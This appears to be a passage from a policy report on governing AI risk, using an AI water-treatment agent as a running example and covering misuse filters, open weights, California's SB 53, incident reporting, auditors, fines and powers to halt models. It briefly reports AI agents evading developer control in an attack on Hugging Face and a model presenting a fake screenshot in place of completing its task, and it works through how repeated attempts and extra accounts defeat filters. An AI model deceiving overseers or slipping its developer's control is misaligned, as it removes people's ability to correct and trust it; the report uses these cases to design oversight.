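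The benefit disappears if all three suppliers adapted the same foundation model. This could easily happen, because investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, according to Pendleton and colleagues, and computing resources are similarly concentrated, according to SC Media. The NIST concept note mentions AI bills of materials, which are lists of the components in an AI product. A regulator could use these lists to find out whether three agents share a model, but a single utility could not, because it does not know what the others have bought.

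Isolating systems stops a failure or an intruder from moving between them. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet. They had default passwords or none, and nothing separated them from the rest of the network.

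The nine agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This works well if the AI only gives advice. But an agent that sets the pumps needs a connection into the plant, and an attacker who took over the agent could use it too. The utility therefore cannot have both a remotely hosted controller and complete isolation. It could run the model on its own premises, but it would have to buy the hardware, and updates and support from the supplier would be slower. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision that adds a discussion of water systems, applies zero-trust principles, under which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network.

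### Old equipment and small budgets

Some operators cannot follow this advice. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the sector needed such guidance 15 or 20 years ago. Some industrial systems have run for decades, and their owners cannot replace or even isolate them without risking the service. This limitation is a serious objection to requiring every operator to install the same safeguards, and a reason to keep AI away from equipment that operators cannot safely isolate.

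Strand was responding to *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the OT Cyber Coalition, a trade group, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The paper makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering basic cybersecurity, AI tools for defenders, and resilience during disruption. The coalition also asks for protection for equipment that can't be patched and better funding for poorer operators. Its members include companies that sell industrial security and could gain from this spending. Still, the emphasis on keeping services running is sensible, because it helps whether an attacker or a faulty AI agent caused the disruption.

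In the Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues are more optimistic about money. They recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies ensure AI in infrastructure meets established resilience standards, and argue that the current AI boom can cover the cost if the work starts now. But the boom's investors mostly fund AI companies, while the water utility has to pay for six extra people a day. Without grants or a charge on AI suppliers, the money would probably come from higher water bills.

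### What developers can do

Developers use several layers of protection against misuse. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour. One layer is rarely enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes an account after five attempts, the chance per account is about 5%. The attacker could still make 100 attempts by opening 20 accounts, which is a reason to check users' identities before giving them access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

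Virologists and security engineers have legitimate uses for some of those abilities, so a developer can reserve them for verified users. This disadvantages independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them, and it fails if a criminal steals a verified account. Filters also block innocent requests. An operator dealing with a chlorine leak may ask questions that resemble those of someone planning a gas attack, so the utility should check in advance that its AI agent will answer them.

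A thief could bypass all these protections by stealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and running a private copy. Developers can restrict who has access to the weights and limit how fast data leaves the servers. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second, but 93 days at one megabit a second. The slower limit gives security staff longer to notice a theft, but it also hampers the developer's own engineers and would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

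Barrett and colleagues also recommend staged release where appropriate, giving a model to a small group before offering it more widely. This can reveal common problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. It is much less useful for detecting rare misuse. If one user in a million would attempt a biological attack, a trial with 10,000 users would have a 99% chance of including no such user.

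These measures do little to prevent accidents, since a filter for weapons questions would not stop a model from misreading a faulty chlorine sensor. Developers can help most with accidents by testing for failures that many customers would share, warning those customers, and keeping the previous version available so they can switch back.

### When anyone can download the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot filter requests, close accounts or see misuse. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, often at little cost. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old copies. The developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, but someone who had that material might be able to train the model on it.

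Open weights have advantages for an operator. The water utility could run the model without an outside connection and keep the same version for years, even if the developer went bankrupt. But if someone found a defect, the developer might not know whom to warn and could not itself install the fix at the 30 plants.

The case for keeping weights closed is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a pathogen than for one that mainly predicts chlorine levels. A framework that treats all open models alike would either allow the release of models that are too dangerous or deprive operators of a useful safeguard.

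### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk, and they also doubt that restricting models should be the priority. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, leaving time to adapt, and they think people can keep control of it through familiar methods such as fail-safes and limited access.

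"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. The same persuasive email could be honest marketing or the start of a fraud, so an email provider's filters may be a better defence than the model's refusal to write it. The paper also argues that keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands would get harder as training became cheaper, and would create single points of failure. It favours putting more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

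Some evidence on cyberattacks supports using established security controls. Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) reports experts' view that these controls could largely contain the threat from AI agents. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in a widespread attack. The attacker got into devices with stolen login details, helped by weak passwords and the lack of a second login check. Better login security would have helped protect the devices whichever AI model the attacker used.

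The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The money could pay for useful work, but a foundation with ties to an AI developer has an interest in remedies that leave the developer's models unrestricted.

Slow adoption is less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on cautious adoption, especially in areas such as critical infrastructure, but according to the Carnegie study, safeguards there are already falling behind.

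Some harms also spread too fast for resilience alone to contain them. Suppose a new pathogen has infected 100 people by the time doctors notice it, and the total doubles every week. If a vaccine takes 100 days, about 2 million people will have been infected before the first dose. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months. Other harms are irreversible. Once a thief has decrypted a stolen archive, nobody can make its contents secret again. This is a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold details of the cryptographic weaknesses their models found.

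The main benefit of restricting a model is time to prepare. If other developers would reach the same ability a year later, holding back one model gives society a year to prepare vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA or replace weak encryption. The delay achieves little if nobody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about enforcement are a reason to expect short delays, but even a short delay could be valuable before an epidemic.

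The choice of safeguards should depend on how quickly a harm spreads compared with how quickly people can respond, and on whether they can repair the damage. An AI agent managing water treatment could contaminate the water while doing its normal job, so restricting who can use the model would hardly help. The water can reach homes before a laboratory detects the contamination, but it stops flowing once the utility corrects the treatment, so resilience is the better remedy. The case for restricting access is much stronger for a model that could guide a novice through making an epidemic virus, though society would still need vaccines.

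### What remains at the water utility

The utility's central estimate was a 1 in 2,500 chance of mass harm each year. Suppose such an event would make 10,000 people seriously ill. The table adds three safeguards in turn, with invented figures for how well each works:

| Safeguard added | Main effect | Yearly chance of mass harm | People seriously ill | Average illnesses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
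| None | – | 1 in 2,500 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Limits that halve the number of dangerous commands | Lower probability | 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Independent controller that stops three-quarters of the remaining events | Lower probability | 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Valves that confine the water to two-fifths of the city | Lower consequence | 1 in 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.2 |

Stored water and tankers would also reduce the consequence, because people could drink safely while engineers repaired the plant. *Cyber Physical Resilience*, by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), proposes minimum delivery objectives for essential services. If the city's objective were 20 litres of safe water per person each day, the utility would have to deliver 10 million litres a day, or 500 loads in 20,000-litre tankers. It should find out before an emergency whether it could get enough tankers.

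The residual risk is still 1 in 20,000 a year. If the safeguards worked as assumed, the earlier uncertainty range would become about 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 1,300. They might work less well, for example if a storm cut the power to both the controller and the valves. The utility should also compare this risk with that of its old controller. If the old controller was safer and cost only slightly more in chemicals, the best safeguard would be to remove the agent.

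If failures were independent across 30 plants, the chance of at least one such event would be about 1 in 670 a year. The chance that many plants would fail in the same storm is unknown. Controllers independent of the shared agent would reduce that chance too, since they would keep working when the agent failed, unless all 30 utilities had bought the same controller.

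## Checking compliance, reporting incidents and stopping a dangerous system

The water utility's residual risk of 1 in 20,000 a year is correct only if the backup controller stays on. If staff turned it off after too many false alarms, the risk would return to 1 in 5,000, but the utility's documents would still show the lower figure. A framework therefore needs a way for outsiders to find out what people do, and consequences for breaking their promises. The main tools are audits, incident reports, scheduled revisions, penalties and the power to halt the system.

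### California's law in its first year

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's copy of the law, large frontier developers must publish and comply with a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

Developers must also give the state information that the public does not see. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such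 as the police, within 24 hours.

The attack on Hugging Face in July showed how much these duties leave out. OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the public broadcaster KQED. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. The law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 22 August it asked California to add monitoring of models during training and stronger cybersecurity rules to the law (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

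The published frameworks also vary in quality. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the law by publishing a cursory document that describes its practices in general terms. The law gives developers a reason to write this way, because a promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release.

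The rest of the law's first year is hard to judge because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. State legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, and until then the public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported.

On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced several stronger bills, none of which is law yet. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit the computing power developers use for AI research and could eventually limit how fast models advance.

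### Incidents and near misses

Operators of infrastructure already have to report many failures, often much faster than AI developers do:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US grid reliability standards | A cyberattack that compromises or disrupts essential control systems | 1 hour |
| US Department of Energy | More than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more | 6 hours |
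| US drinking water rules | An outbreak or other immediate danger from tap water | 24 hours, to warn the public |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | A significant cyber incident at an essential service | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
| EU code of practice for AI models | A model's involvement in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
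| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |

CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious cyber incidents in many sectors, but only once a detailed rule takes effect. The cybersecurity agency CISA had postponed that rule until May 2026, so operators should check whether it now applies to them.

The operators' rules work well for a blackout or a break-in, but none specifically requires operators to identify the AI model involved, so officials could miss a shared defect.

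The rules also leave out most near misses. The water utility estimated earlier that its agent gives four dangerous commands a year, and that one gets past the automatic limits every five years. Nobody has to report these commands if the water stays safe. Together, the 30 utilities would see 120 dangerous commands a year, six of which would get past the limits. If they pooled their records, they could find a shared defect within months, whereas one utility might wait years for a second example.

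In aviation, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. People are more likely to admit an error if they will not lose their licence for it.

Warning signs at developers can look harmless too. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes a model that was supposed to update a web app but instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If OpenAI had been required to investigate its agents' message board within days of first noticing it in May, it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A sensible rule would require developers to report attempts to get around a control, whether or not they succeeded, since requiring a government report for every odd answer would overwhelm officials.

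### Who audits the developer

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its framework, or whether the framework is good enough. The difference matters for a company like xAI, which could pass a strict compliance audit because it has promised so little.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, large developers would need only an outside audit of compliance with their chosen framework, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate.

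The verifier would report at least every six months and send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to get them dropped through negotiation. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier another seven to assess them. The bill does not list refusing a recommended fix as a punishable violation, although Commerce could make some fixes mandatory by rule.

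Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires and pays its verifier. Illinois's audit law works the same way but has vaguer requirements for auditors. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom in Illinois, as auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, but a strict auditor could still lose next year's contract. The market is also tiny. An auditor with five possible customers would lose a fifth of its market by offending one.

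Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because verifiers could compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke the licence of one that did poor work. Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work if victims could also sue them for carelessness, but this protection leaves the licensing official as almost the only person able to punish bad auditing.

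Pollution auditing offers good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

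The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Still, the result is a strong reason to let a regulator assign verifiers from a licensed list and pay them from fees charged to all developers. Developers could be allowed to object to a verifier with a real conflict of interest. The main practical difficulty is that few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise, and a random choice might send a biology specialist to examine cyber risks.

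### Revision and penalties

A framework needs fixed review dates because it can go out of date without anyone noticing. It should also be reviewed early after certain events, such as a new model, a serious near miss or a safeguard failing a test. LawAI warned California, in comments on a draft policy report, that lawmakers tend to leave updating mechanisms out of AI bills unless someone champions them. It added that rules could become too broad as well as too narrow, since some systems may prove harmless.

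SB 53 lets each company decide what to change when it reviews its framework each year. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review those requirements every year. The department could then raise the standard for every company without a new law. But a hostile or uninterested department could leave the standard low, and the bill's restrictions on state laws would then prevent California from setting a higher one.

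The state laws cap fines at between $1 million and $3 million, while the draft that became the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The introduced bill keeps that figure. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, but a violation that lasted a year could cost it $365 million under the federal bill.

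The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use them.

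A large fine deters little if nobody expects to be caught. If a developer could save $5 million by skipping a set of safety tests, with a 1 in 10 chance of discovery, a $1 million fine would have an expected cost of only $100,000, and the developer would still expect to profit from breaking the rule. A $300 million fine would have an expected cost of $30 million, which is more than the developer would save. Better audits and protections for employees who report violations also help by raising the chance of discovery.

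### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

A fine comes too late to stop a model that is about to cause a catastrophe. In June 2026 the US government stopped a model quickly, but it used a power that Congress had not designed for that purpose.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, over concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Bullock explains that in practice this meant removing the model from public use altogether. Anthropic's Mythos model was also removed, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Both models became available again on 1 July.

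Bullock argues that the process was a serious problem, but takes no position on whether the decision was wise. The danger apparently surprised the government, and officials improvised with legally questionable powers that gave the company no due process. The Center for American Progress described the result as de facto licensing, run in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Other developers could not tell from the episode what would get their models banned, or what to fix to avoid a ban.

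### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

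The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that is "present or impending". The two texts differ more in who decides, and when:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| When a court considers the case | Normally after a final order; a provisional order can last 45 days before that | Before the halt |
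| How the court treats Commerce's judgement | Overturns it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" |
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They register and certify themselves |
| Incident reports from developers | 72 hours | 15 days for serious incidents |

Critics said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm a halt might do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that many state safety laws would lose their force, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

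In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government should be able to halt a model first and go to court afterwards, since some AI disasters would be irreversible. The Commerce Department would also depend heavily on an evaluator chosen by the developer, which might be its only source of information from inside the company.

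The word "imminent" is also a problem, because an official may know that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen without knowing of anyone who plans to try. The risk is foreseeable, but a judge might not call it imminent until an attacker had started, when there might not be enough time to find the evidence. 陈 (2026) notes in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the draft's threshold.

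There is a serious case for limiting the power to halt a model. Officials could threaten to use it to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor, and a company with millions of customers might give in without contesting the threat. Even an honest mistake would be expensive. A 45-day halt of the earlier model, which was worth $200 billion a year to society, would cost about $25 billion. Hashim, who thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety, accepts that a capricious government had targeted the company.

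The same figures show why the standard of proof should not be too high. A 45-day halt is worthwhile if it prevents more than about a 1 in 400 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, but a judge could easily consider that chance too speculative to count as imminent. At the model's ordinary risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, however, the chance over 45 days is only about 1 in 8,000, so the halt would cost more than it saved. This supports letting officials order a halt before a disaster becomes likely, but only when new evidence sharply raises the risk.

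Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino says courts should act quickly in an emergency and apply a meaningful standard, because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused. But he accepts that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and that it is probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 people and $1 billion, which came from California law.

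According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. On 7 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

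Cimino says in reply that the new power would not replace export controls or other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If export controls remained available, officials could repeat the June withdrawal without going to court. Otherwise, the draft's slow procedure would be the government's only way to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exclusivity clause that covers even the president, so critics who prefer that bill cannot object to the draft for its exclusivity alone.

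The critics have the better argument about timing. If an attack had a 1% chance of happening each day, there would be a 26% chance of it happening during a month of court proceedings. The FRONTIER Act allows an immediate order but limits abuse by requiring the secretary to give reasons, tell Congress within three days, and make a new written finding every 90 days to keep a final order in force. Its weakness is that developers generally cannot ask a court to lift an unjustified provisional order. Allowing a judge to review provisional orders within a week would protect developers better without delaying the initial halt.

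Neither text is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was still with a House committee in September, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January, when the next Congress begins.

Stopping a model can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If Commerce switched off the model behind the 30 dosing agents, every plant would need its fallback on the same day. The FRONTIER Act lets an order apply only to particular users or purposes, so the secretary could block the model's use for hacking and leave water treatment running. If the dosing itself were the danger, the utilities would need authority to disconnect their agents immediately, and staff on every shift who knew how.

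### Liability and insurance

Some people would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause than have officials approve their safeguards. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it knows its own models better than any regulator. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California lawmakers dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. Injured people may still be able to sue under ordinary law.

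Liability works much less well for the largest losses, because a bankrupt company stops paying. The earlier developer could spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000:

| Who bears the loss | Most they could lose | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $8 billion |
| A developer worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $800 million |
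| A developer worth $50 billion | $50 billion | $40 million |

Neither developer would buy the safeguard just to avoid being sued. A company might still buy it to protect its reputation or because its managers care about the victims.

Compulsory insurance does not close this gap. If the law required $1 billion of cover, a premium that matched the expected payout would be $1 million a year without the safeguard and $200,000 with it. The $800,000 annual saving is too small to justify spending $2 billion on the safeguard. Insurers also tend to exclude disasters that could bankrupt them.

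The American nuclear industry offers a partial model. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. Because they share the cost, each owner has a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, but $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

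Another approach, proposed by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is for courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money to do so. Courts would have to estimate how close each accident came to disaster, which would be difficult and open to dispute.

Insurance is much more useful for losses that insurers can pay. A group of insurers could cover the water utility's possible $500 million disaster, and they could inspect the plant and charge less if it had a second sensor. If a disaster could cost more than any company owns, a framework has to require safeguards in advance, because nobody could collect the full damages afterwards.

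### A checklist for judging a framework

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which events count as catastrophic? | The definition omits malfunctions, or counts only the company's own losses |
| Who has to follow the rules? | A dangerous system escapes because it is small, narrow or not yet on sale |
| How did the team look for scenarios? | Every scenario has happened before, and nobody recorded the ones they rejected |
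| How uncertain are the estimates? | A single figure appears with no period, range or assumptions |
| Who decided how much risk is acceptable? | The company set its own limit, and outsiders cannot tell what it is |
| Has anyone tested the safeguards? | Two safeguards share a sensor or a model, or staff have never worked without the AI |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company does, and the audit covers only whether it kept its own promises |
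| Who learns about near misses? | Reports begin only after an injury, or nobody compares them across companies |
| When must someone revise the rules? | There is no fixed date, and a new model does not trigger a review |
| What does breaking the rules cost? | The expected fine is smaller than the saving |
| Who can stop the system tonight? | Nobody can act before a long hearing, or the service has no fallback |
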